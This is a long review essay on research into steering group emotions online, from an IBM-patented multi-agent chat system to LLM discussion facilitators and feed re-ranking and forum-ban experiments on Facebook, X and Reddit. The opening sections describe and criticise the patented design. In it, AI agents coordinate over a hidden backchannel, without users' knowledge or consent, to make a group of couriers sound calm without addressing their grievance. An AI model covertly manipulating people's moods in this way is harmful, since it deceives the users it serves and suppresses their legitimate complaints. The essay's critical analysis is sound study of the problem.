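On Stratumseind, the system had to infer people's mood mostly from noise and movement, and could respond only by changing the lamps or alerting the police. In an online group, people put much of what they feel into words, and software can reply in the same chat. Koch, Nahulan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions*, propose a network of AI agents that would take part in a group's conversations, detect its mood and nudge it towards what they call "positive affective convergence", meaning that members' feelings become more alike and more pleasant.

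The design comes from an IBM patent application filed in September 2023. Koch and colleagues still described it as pending in July 2025. Patent Leaderboard's *Fernando Luiz Koch*, a list of Koch's granted patents, doesn't include it, but the list's newest entry dates from August 2025, so the patent may have been granted since. The application isn't evidence that IBM has built the system, and a grant wouldn't show that the system calms people.

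### One angry message

Suppose a delivery company installs this system in the group chat it runs for its couriers. A courier called Marta writes that the company has docked her pay for the third week running and asks whether this is happening to anyone else.

The software first classifies Marta's mood by scoring how positive or negative her message is, then using word lists and trained classifiers to look for particular emotions. It would probably label her "angry". If she has been complaining for days, the software combines the readings into a mood pattern, based on how strong the feeling is and how long it lasts.

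The agents then pool their readings. A clustering algorithm, which groups items by similarity, puts Marta's pattern with those of other couriers who have been writing angrily. The system determines the prevailing mood from how often each mood occurs, how intense it is and how long it lasts. It labels each cluster of conversations positive, negative or neutral. The agent talking to Marta still has her message, but the description of the group that guides its strategy contains only moods.

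Next, the system chooses a type of response, such as sympathy, encouragement, gentle humour or reframing (suggesting another way to look at the problem). A generative model writes the reply, such as a message telling Marta that three weeks of this must be exhausting, or a joke about restaurant queues. Finally, the system monitors the mood and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the timing and style of later messages and which agent sends them. If Marta cheers up after the joke, the system may use humour more often with other angry couriers.

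The system doesn't check whether the company really docked Marta's pay or pass her complaint to someone who could correct the problem. It succeeds if she sounds less angry, even if that is because she has given up.

### Coordination behind the chat

Koch and colleagues describe several ways to set up the agents. In one, each person has a private assistant that can't read the group's chat, but the assistants share information in the background to work out how the group feels. In the most ambitious version, several agents talk to different users in the same online space and use a "hidden backchannel" to share mood readings and coordinate joint responses in real time.

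In the courier chat, one agent could sympathise with Marta while another got her colleague talking about the weekend. A third could assure someone who was about to support Marta that such problems usually resolve themselves. To the couriers, these conversations would seem separate. Koch and colleagues describe no step at which users learn about the coordination or agree to it.

People dispute whether this counts as manipulation, but it would affect what the couriers know about each other. Marta had asked a factual question, and a few cheerful replies followed by silence would suggest that the answer was no. If people decide whether to act based on what they think others feel, as the research on riots suggests, agents that make a group sound calm could keep its members from acting together, even if everyone is as angry as before. If the couriers later found out, they would all share a new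 grievance against the company, which the elaborated social identity model predicts would unite them.

One of the paper's examples has a similar problem. When a user is sad or angry because someone is bullying them online, the agents guide the user towards sympathetic people and make the distressing content less visible. This may well help, but Koch and colleagues don't mention doing anything about the bully.

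The other examples are more benign. In one, a shopper is frustrated that a product is out of stock, and the assistant offers sympathy and alternatives. Plenty of anger in group chats is like this, or comes from somebody who is tired and snaps at a teammate, and a kind word may be enough. But the system has no step for distinguishing the tired teammate from Marta, and treats both as targets for "affective alignment" because their moods differ from the group's.

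### Where the results should be

In their abstract, Koch and colleagues promise experimental results on how well the system senses and steers a group's mood. The paper contains diagrams and three imagined scenarios, but no participants, measurements or comparisons. Koch and colleagues still conclude that the framework "proves effective" in several configurations.

The case for the system therefore depends on earlier research, most of it about emotional contagion. Koch and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Sigal Barsade for the claim that members of a group catch each other's moods, and Facebook's news feed experiment for the claim that this also happens online. They then warn that one sarcastic remark can set off an "epidemic of grumpiness". Even if both studies are right, they concern moods that spread between people. A joke from a program may not have the same effect as a joke from a friend,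 especially if the program belongs to a company that has docked the group members' pay.

They also cite a system by Bosse and colleagues that monitors a team for "downward emotion spirals" and suggests encouraging messages. Like ASCRIBE, it is built on the assumption that emotions are contagious and does not test it. A quiz game by Dohsaka and colleagues, with two human players and two agents, comes closer to a real test. Empathic agents made the players more satisfied and got them to say more, but the players had no grievance.

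The general idea has since gained better support. *Emotion regulation contagion drives reduction in negative intergroup emotions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught some members of each group to feel less negative by reinterpreting events. The members then interacted. The more members the researchers had trained, the less emotion the untrained members reported, and the group as a whole changed reliably once more than 40% had received the training.

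It therefore seems possible to change how a group feels by influencing only some of its members. But the language of reinterpretation also spread, which suggests that people passed on a way of understanding events, a process closer to social appraisal than to catching a mood. The people who passed it on were also fellow participants, not software. Nobody has shown that the 40% figure applies to AI agents, but if it did, one bot in a group of ten would fall far short of it. A network of private assistants could reach everyone, so the version of Koch's design that users would find hardest to notice may also be the most likely to work.

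### A bot that shows everyone the graph

*GremoBot* (Peng, Kim and Ma, 2019) describes a more open approach, in which a bot posts the same message to the whole team in Slack, a workplace chat program. The bot uses commercial software to score each message from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and averages the scores over 90 seconds. It intervenes when the average falls below 0.33, when three of the last ten messages were negative, or when nobody has written anything for 30 to 42 seconds, depending on the task. It then posts an encouraging remark, a graph of the group's mood and a tip, such as a reminder of how many items the team still has to choose. The researchers wrote the remarks and tips in advance.

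Nine teams of three graduate students tried the bot on three 15-minute tasks. They ranked items for surviving in a desert, thought up environmental activities, and debated how to promote a computer business. Afterwards they rated how useful and how annoying the bot was, each from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

| Task | Interventions after silence | Interventions after negative messages | Useful for noticing negative emotion | Annoying |
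|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert survival | 48 | 33 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Debate | 71 | 13 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Environmental ideas | 19 | 9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The bot detected negativity most often in the survival task, where the students found it least useful and most annoying. One student explained that a group has to discuss what could go wrong to make a good decision. A team working through a desert survival scenario will naturally write a lot about thirst and death, even when its members are getting on well. Another student said the graph showed her team's mood falling when the team didn't think it was.

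Some students did like the graph. One felt happier and more relaxed when the line rose, and another typed faster when it fell. But every team had the bot, and the researchers didn't measure the students' emotions separately, so the study can't establish whether GremoBot changed how anyone felt. Peng and colleagues call for a controlled experiment. The more useful finding is that students could see when the bot got the mood wrong and ignore it, which Marta couldn't do because she never saw the reading.

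### Feedback before posting

Feedback can also go to one person at a time. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) asked people to reply to a comment by "Eva", who called abortion morally wrong in all circumstances. Some participants could see a chart of the emotions in Eva's comment, with advice on making her less emotional. Others saw a chart of the emotions in their own draft, with advice on making it more neutral. A control group saw no chart. Eva's comment was a fixed text and she never answered, so the experiment tested how people write to a stranger and did not measure effects on a group.

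Su and colleagues' total of 211 participants includes two preliminary studies; the main comparison covered 103 people. A classifier rated the replies of those who saw Eva's emotions as containing less hate speech than the control group's, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues report no such overall difference for people who saw their own emotions. Neither chart made the replies sound happier. The average sadness score was 14% in the control group, 22% among people who saw Eva's emotions and 20% among those who saw their own, but these differences could be due to chance.

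The drop in hate speech is uncertain for two reasons. It was one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't correctly recall what feedback they had received, which removed 22 of the 50 people who saw Eva's emotions but only 15 of the 51 who saw their own. People who pay attention to a chart may also write more carefully, so the exclusions may have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

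The emotion scores are also doubtful, because the software mostly counts emotional words. It rated the control group's replies as 46% "happy" on average, which seems implausibly high for an argument about abortion. One participant had mentioned abortion after rape, and their fear score fell when the word "rape" was gone. People could therefore get better scores from a tool like this by not naming what upsets them.

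Newer software makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Rakshit (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, found that language models match human judgements of emotional intensity in disputes more closely than earlier methods do. But even a perfectly accurate anger score wouldn't show whether the anger was justified.

Some people who saw an analysis of their own draft resented it. One wrote that "it really just feels like I'm being censored", and another called the tool judgmental. Nobody who saw the analysis of Eva's comment complained of censorship, though Eva had no chance to object. People seem to mind less when the software analyzes someone else's feelings.

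### AI facilitators in live groups

Recent controlled experiments have used language models as facilitators to help groups talk and make decisions in live discussions. These trials were much larger than GremoBot's, but they measured participation and agreement more closely than emotion.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, which made the wrong city look best, so a group could find the right city only by sharing what its members knew. The researchers randomly assigned each group to get no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator without professional training, or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds.

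Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help and 47% of those with a human facilitator. GPT-4o likely got more members to contribute by addressing them individually, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

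This didn't lead to better decisions. The best city won in 23% of groups with GPT-4o and 31% of groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. Frustration and willingness to work with the same group again didn't differ between conditions. But frustration was low in every condition, since people had little reason to care strongly about an imaginary city, so there was little room to reduce it.

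*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation of real money between three charities. Each member then proposed a split. In the larger of two studies, 675 people did this once without a facilitator and twice with an LLM facilitator, which either summarised the discussion or tried to correct common problems, such as agreeing too early.

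Neither kind of facilitator brought the members' proposals significantly closer together, yet people preferred having one. They said this was mainly because it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal than before, perhaps because it is hard to stay silent in a group of three. Facilitators also shifted the share going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened.

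Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis that revealed these shifts, and with nine charities in the study, a few shifts might occur by chance. If the result holds up, though, a company couldn't show that its chat agent was neutral by asking users whether they liked it.

The stated aim in that experiment was agreement, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went. A facilitator can also have the opposite aim. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised trials in which a bot called Alex joined ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare and raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. It widened the range of arguments even when its label identified it as an AI. This suggests that an agent can influence a group without hiding that it is an AI or treating disagreement as a fault.

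None of these trials involved a group in open conflict, where a mood-steering system would have the most to do. Simulated people may be a poor substitute for such a group. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites research in which groups of language models behaved differently from human groups and agents systematically missed the dynamics of conflict.

IBM's *The workplace learns to feel* reports that companies are already trying out AI that flags stress, frustration and disengagement before employees mention them. Employees are often angry about something their employer did, and the employer also controls the software. A fair test would give groups a real grievance, such as an unfair rule about how the experimenters pay them, and randomly assign a calming agent to half of the groups. The researchers would then measure how angry people felt and whether they still got the rule changed.

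## Facebook, X and Reddit: experiments that changed the feed

Unlike a chat agent, a social media platform can influence a group without writing anything, by changing what people read. Friends and followed accounts usually post more than a person can read, so a ranking algorithm chooses which posts appear in each feed and in what order. Researchers have changed that selection or order, which they call re-ranking, to see whether this affects readers' moods or their views of political opponents. These experiments took place in people's real feeds, unlike the trials of chat agents, and most ran during an American election campaign, when people had reasons to be angry.

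### A week on Facebook

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University wanted to know whether the emotions in friends' posts affected what people wrote. They published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

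Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained one from a negative list. Each time a person opened the feed, Facebook left out some of the positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person. For two control groups, Facebook left out a similar proportion of posts at random. The omitted posts remained visible on friends' own pages.

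People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per 10,000 words they wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones per 10,000. An average participant wrote roughly 200 words that week, so the largest of these effects is about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues reply that at Facebook's scale even the smallest effect would have added up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is true, but the total is large because Facebook has so many users, and it doesn't mean that anybody's week was noticeably worse.

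The experiment also measured only what people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact while feeling as cheerful as before. In that case people would be following a norm about what to post, much as the identity account predicts, and no emotion would have spread.

Counting words is a poor way to tell these possibilities apart. For example, it counts the "good" in "Not a good day" as positive. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) compared Facebook posts with what young adults said they felt at various points during the day. In four studies, the emotion words in people's posts neither predicted their reported feelings nor were predicted by them. Ratings by human judges who read the same posts consistently predicted how people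 felt, so the posts contained information about emotion that the word counts missed.

The results count against the rival idea that other people's happiness online makes readers miserable by comparison. People who saw fewer happy posts began writing slightly less positive posts themselves. They also wrote about 3% less overall, which may be because a duller feed gives people less to respond to.

The paper is now better known for the argument over consent. Facebook relied on the data policy that users accept when they open an account. Cornell's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts critics' objections that participants had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and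 Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. The experiment did badly on consent, which is one common test of whether influence is manipulation.

Later experiments on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election, looked at political attitudes instead of mood. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four changes that researchers tried: reducing reshared posts, showing people less from sources that shared their politics, removing political adverts, and putting posts in chronological order. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. But a chronological feed can contain as many insults as any other,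 and so can one with more posts from the other side. The experiments changed where posts came from or how they travelled, but did not test the effect of picking out hostile posts.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Language models made it practical to pick out hostile posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published a later version in 2025. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later.

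The server picked out political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to working with the other side and a biased view of the facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of half. It took these posts from other participants' feeds and chose ones that matched the reader's politics. After three days without changes, the new ranking ran for seven days.

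The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate supporters of the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their time on X, so few can have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

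Piccardi and colleagues also asked people about their emotions through short questions in the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger was about 5 points lower among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher among those who saw more. Sadness moved about 4 points in the same directions. Calm and excitement didn't change.

The survey after the experiment no longer showed these differences. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the emotional effects were short-lived, which is plausible, but the two measurements also differed. The questions in the feed came immediately after the place where a hostile post had appeared or would have appeared, so they recorded people's first reaction. The final survey asked how often in the past week social media had made them feel angry, with five answers from "never" to "all the time". Brief anger several times a day might not have changed anyone's answer.

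The change in warmth lasted at least until the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, but nobody measured it a week later.

### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested new ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election and the inauguration. Jonathan Stray and his colleagues held a competition for the algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned American adults to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' normal feeds, and analysed the 9,386 who kept the study's browser extension for at least a week. They published the results in March 2026.

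In the names of two rankings, "bridging" refers to qualities that might help divided people talk, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The last two columns give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
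| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and moral outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts, a fifth of the feed, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
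| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The polarization column measures affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The measure combines the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny. In a line of 100 people ordered from least to most polarized, it would move someone in the middle by about one place.

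On the thermometer, the average gap between the two parties was about 40 degrees, and the rankings reduced it by about 1.5. Somebody who had rated their own side at 75 and the other at 35 might now say 74 and 35.5. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth, though that comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it would feel to anyone.

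The evidence for the 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap is also weaker than the evidence for the combined index, because the fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues say that people became warmer to the other side and cooler to their own, but neither change was significant separately. They compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1, but Piccardi's figure is a change in warmth towards the other party, while theirs is a change in the gap and could come partly from people liking their own party less.

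The study had ten main outcomes, so there was also a fair chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would combine them. The effect is probably real but very small.

The size of the effect may partly reflect how little time participants spent with the altered feed. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. Their phones showed the normal feed. Participants in Piccardi's study had agreed to use X only in a browser, and they had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day.

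The new rankings made people's experience slightly worse. In surveys, people reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which Stray and colleagues describe as an increase in reports of negative experiences. Most of the fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer", or that the rankings needed more testing with users.

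People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Platforms sometimes argue that a gentler feed would lose them business, and on these figures the loss would be small. Stray also argues that small effects matter when a platform can sustain them. Watching an advert or taking a quiz reduces the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off. He describes the effects of a new algorithm, by contrast, as permanent and "potentially compounding". Six months is long for an experiment, but the results can't establish that the effects are permanent or that they compound.

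### What happened when toxic posts disappeared

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, that people felt worse when nobody was rude to them online.

Their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if software predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. For most participants with the filter, the next post moved up to fill the space. Some of the control group saw their normal feed, and others had a similar amount of content hidden at random. The recruitment adverts described a paid opportunity to improve one's social media experience and didn't mention that posts or comments would be hidden.

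Toxic content made up about 7.8% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what those with the filter saw. After six weeks, among the 664 people who had provided usable data, those with the filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations. On clinical scales, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by about one point out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31%. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so gaps in conversations don't seem to have caused the harm.

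Loneliness rose by even more, 0.34 standard deviations, while anger barely changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that hostile posts also provide company by showing readers that other people are around, following the same events and fighting over the same things. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the user's own side and only 11% favoured the other, with the rest unclear.

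Other patterns fit this explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero for political independents and for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. Like Marta in the courier chat, a party supporter furious about a court ruling might suddenly seem to be the only one who is angry.

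This result has several limitations. The loneliness figure comes from only about 170 people, because the researchers added the questions late, and it falls to 0.21 when they include a less direct comparison from the earlier participants. Nobody randomly assigned people to have more friends in their feeds, so those patterns could have other causes. Just over half of the 1,394 people who enrolled dropped out of the main analysis, although the filter didn't make dropping out more likely.

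The effect is also surprisingly large. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If both figures are right, hiding one post in thirteen lowers well-being by more than quitting Facebook raises it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which involved three of the same four researchers and much of the same technology, found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, even from the ranking that moved toxic posts down. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they used different questionnaires and people who keep scrolling can still see posts that were moved down. But the Warwick result needs repeating before a platform relies on it.

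Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline, whose victims may never see the posts, so they don't conclude that platforms should leave toxic posts alone. They suggest putting a warning label on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts. Lighter moderation of friends might preserve users' sense of company, but it would also leave up abuse from people they know.

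### What a hostile post passes on

Suppose a Democrat named Claire reads a post by another Democrat that calls Republicans a danger to the country. She might become angry because the writer is angry, which would be emotional contagion. She might decide that something alarming must have happened, which would be social appraisal. Or she might learn what people on her side now think of Republicans and change her own view to match. In all three cases she feels colder towards Republicans afterwards, and a feeling thermometer would record the same number.

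Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts from the reader's own side, and people who saw them became more hostile. This result fits both the identity account and contagion, because the researchers never tried adding hostile posts from the other side. Under contagion, Claire should catch an opponent's anger as easily as an ally's, whereas under the identity account she might still become angry, but at the opponent, because she would learn how much the other side dislikes hers.

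People's anger in the feed changed, but by the final survey only their warmth towards the other party still differed. If the coldness had been only a passing mood, it should have faded along with the anger, so something longer-lasting may have changed, perhaps a belief about the other side. This is only a hint, because the two measures were very different.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did ask about one such belief. Participants estimated how far an average supporter of the other party would justify political violence, and the rankings made no significant difference. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking, which the researchers designed to correct false impressions of the other side, moved these estimates slightly in the wrong direction, though this could be chance. The researchers also found no effect when they asked in the feed whether reading the platform that day made people angry, sad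 or disgusted, but few people answered, and the question didn't follow a hostile post as Piccardi's had. So polarization fell a little without any measurable change in anger or in this belief. Nobody asked whether people thought the other side hated them.

People in a network sometimes become angry together because they have all heard the same news. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that offline events drove every major shift in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year. The most hostile and like-minded networks magnified these shifts, and divisive events also drew in people who hadn't been inclined to hostility before. Hostility could still spread from person to person, but this would amplify the reaction to events rather than start it. Ranking posts differently might reduce the amplification, but people would still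 find out about a police killing or a disputed election result.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could show people the same angry post, tell half of them that an ally wrote it and the other half that an opponent did, and then ask both groups how they feel and what they think each side believes. This would repeat the Science Museum test with posts instead of dots. None of the feed experiments varied who seemed to have written a post.

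### A few very loud members

A feed can also give people a false idea of how angry their group is. In three studies reported in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,090 Americans to estimate how common harmful posting was. *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people thought 43% of Reddit users posted severely toxic comments and 47% of Facebook users shared false news. The real figures were between 3% and 8.5%. Wording may explain some of the gap, since people might count milder rudeness as "severely toxic", but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

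SciTechDaily's *Why Social Media Feels So Toxic Even When It Isn't* reports Lee and colleagues' explanation that a small number of very active users write much of the harmful content and readers mistake them for the public. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 members, 50 are furious and post 20 times a day, while the other 950 are calm and post once a day. They write 1,000 furious posts and 950 calm ones each day, so more than half of the posts are furious even though only 5% of the members are. If the ranking algorithm favours posts that get a reaction, the furious share of what people see may be higher still.

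Readers also misjudge individual posts. William Brady, a psychologist, asked people on Twitter how outraged they had been when they wrote a message, then asked others to judge how outraged the writer had been. Readers tended to see more outrage than the writers reported, and this tendency was stronger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*). In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole group's outrage, how normal hostility was in the group and how extreme its views were.

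Software can make the same mistake as the readers. A system like the one Koch and colleagues propose, which estimates a group's mood partly from how often each emotion occurs, might report that the invented group is furious and try to calm all 1,000 people. Counting angry members would be better than counting angry messages, but many members never post, so the system would still have to guess what they feel.

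False impressions matter because people act on them. Someone who thinks all her fellow supporters are furious may write something furious to fit in, which gives the next reader more evidence that everyone is furious. The appearance of anger can spread this way without anyone catching the feeling. A gentler intervention than hiding posts could be to tell people how few accounts the hostile ones come from.

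The Warwick experiment gives little support for the idea that removing hostile posts corrects people's impressions of others. After six weeks with almost no toxic content on their desktop feeds, participants had barely changed their estimates of how common discrimination was and how generous others were. Six weeks may be too short, or people's views of others may depend on much more than what they read on a desktop computer.

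### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of people scattered among millions of others whose feeds stayed the same. This is a good way to measure how a feed affects its reader, but it can't show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for a whole community, because those people kept reading posts by friends and politicians whose own feeds hadn't changed.

Suppose a new ranking makes each reader slightly less hostile, an effect of 1 on some scale. Those readers may then write less hostile posts, which affect their friends in turn. If each round is 30% as strong as the one before, the total effect is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on, or about 1.4. An experiment on scattered individuals would measure only the initial 1. Later rounds could also shrink the effect, for example if the angriest members noticed that nobody was responding and posted more to compensate.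 If each round cancelled 30% of the one before, the total would be about 0.8. These numbers are made up, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about which case is more realistic.

Stray and colleagues expect the effect on a whole platform to be larger than the one they measured. They cite research showing that less polarized people share less polarizing material, and they argue that politicians and journalists would write more constructively if constructive posts reached more readers. That may be true, but politicians and journalists might also learn to write whatever the software scores highly. The researchers had to drop their bridging measure for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, so on a platform that used it, politicians could have raised their scores just by writing more.

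Changing everyone's feed could also hide a shared complaint more thoroughly than changing one person's. Someone whose feed becomes calmer can still hear about the angry posts from friends, but the friends may not see those posts either if their feeds change too.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to estimate how friends influence each other's emotions. In data from millions of Facebook users, rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in other cities where it wasn't raining. Since rain in one city can hardly have a direct effect on moods in another, this is decent evidence that something passes between friends. But the study again measured only what people wrote, and someone who replies to a friend's story about a ruined wedding with one about her own isn't necessarily sad. It also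 examined ordinary ups and downs, so it is of very little help in understanding a community in the middle of a fight.

A direct test would randomly assign whole communities instead of individuals. For example, researchers could take a large set of Reddit forums, change the feed for every member of half of them, and compare the two groups of forums. They would probably need the platform's help to reach every member, including those on phones. They would probably also need many more than a hundred forums, since an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be very hard to detect with that few.

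Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building feeds that users of Bluesky, a network similar to X, will be able to choose. Letting users choose deals with the problem of consent but makes the effect on a community harder to measure, because people who choose a less hostile feed are likely to differ from those who don't.

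## Bans, removals and delays in online communities

People may never notice that a platform has re-ranked their feed, but they usually notice when it deletes their post or closes the forum where they talk to friends. Closing a forum is the nearest online equivalent of police clearing a square. According to the elaborated social identity model, using force against a whole crowd unites it if members see the force as unfair. If this also holds online, closing a community should provoke more resistance than removing particular posts and telling the writers why.

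Suppose 200 members of a 10,000-member forum post threats. If the platform bans those 200 and explains why, the other 9,800 have little reason to object. If it closes the forum, it punishes everyone. Members who disliked the threats will then probably begin to side with the people who made them, and the group will probably become more hostile to the platform.

### r/The_Donald moves out

The forum r/The_Donald opened on Reddit in June 2015 to support Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In June 2019 Reddit quarantined it over violent comments, removing it from search results and putting a warning page in front of it. In response, the forum's moderators built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it at the top of the forum. On 26 February 2020 Reddit removed some of the moderators and stopped most members from posting, and many of them moved to the new site. Reddit formally banned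 the forum in late June, months after it had gone quiet.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues compared posts from the 120 days before the February restriction with posts on the new site in the 120 days after it. They did the same for r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks doomed them to rejection by women. Reddit banned it in November 2017, and members moved to incels.co. For each daily measure, they fitted one straight line to the data before the move and another to the data after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side, and looked for a jump between the two lines.

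The Trump community shrank after it moved. Daily posts fell by about 14,400, or 55% of the earlier average. The number of people posting each day fell by 65%, and the number of newcomers by 30%. Posts per person rose, but mainly because the keenest members were the ones who moved.

The researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites to find out whether individuals had changed. They found 8,651 matches for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels.

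| Average change per person after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | −43% | −31% |
| Share of posts rated toxic | +32% | +10% (could be chance) |
| Use of "we", "us" and "our" | +20% | No clear change |
| Use of "they" and "their" | +8% | No clear change |
| Hostile words | +8% | +10% |

The identity account predicts the increase in "we" among Trump supporters. Across the whole community, use of these words jumped by about a third after the move and then slowly declined. But people setting up a new website together have other reasons to say "we", and the move coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Comparison with a similar forum that Reddit had left alone would have helped rule out such explanations, but the researchers had none. They did find that the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which set off a burst of posting, didn't explain the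 community-wide changes.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues themselves offer a simpler explanation for the rise in toxic posts. Reddit's staff had no power over the new site, so posts that Reddit would have removed could stay up. People who write more insults because nobody deletes them aren't necessarily angrier about the ban. The increase may also have been temporary. Among posts that mentioned the community's usual opponents, such as Democrats or antifa, the toxic share jumped by 0.9 percentage points and then began to fall. At that rate of decline, the increase would have disappeared after about five months, but the data cover only four. Among people matched by username, there was no clear decline.

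The results for r/Incels fit the prediction less well. Reddit closed that forum outright, and its members also moved together. But neither their toxicity nor their use of "we" clearly rose. The sample had only 286 matched people, so the researchers could have missed a modest change.

### Bans that reduced hostility

Bans have often worked on the platform that imposes them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review studies of five forums that Reddit banned in 2015 for breaking its harassment rules. Members who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterwards, and their attempts to set up replacement forums failed.

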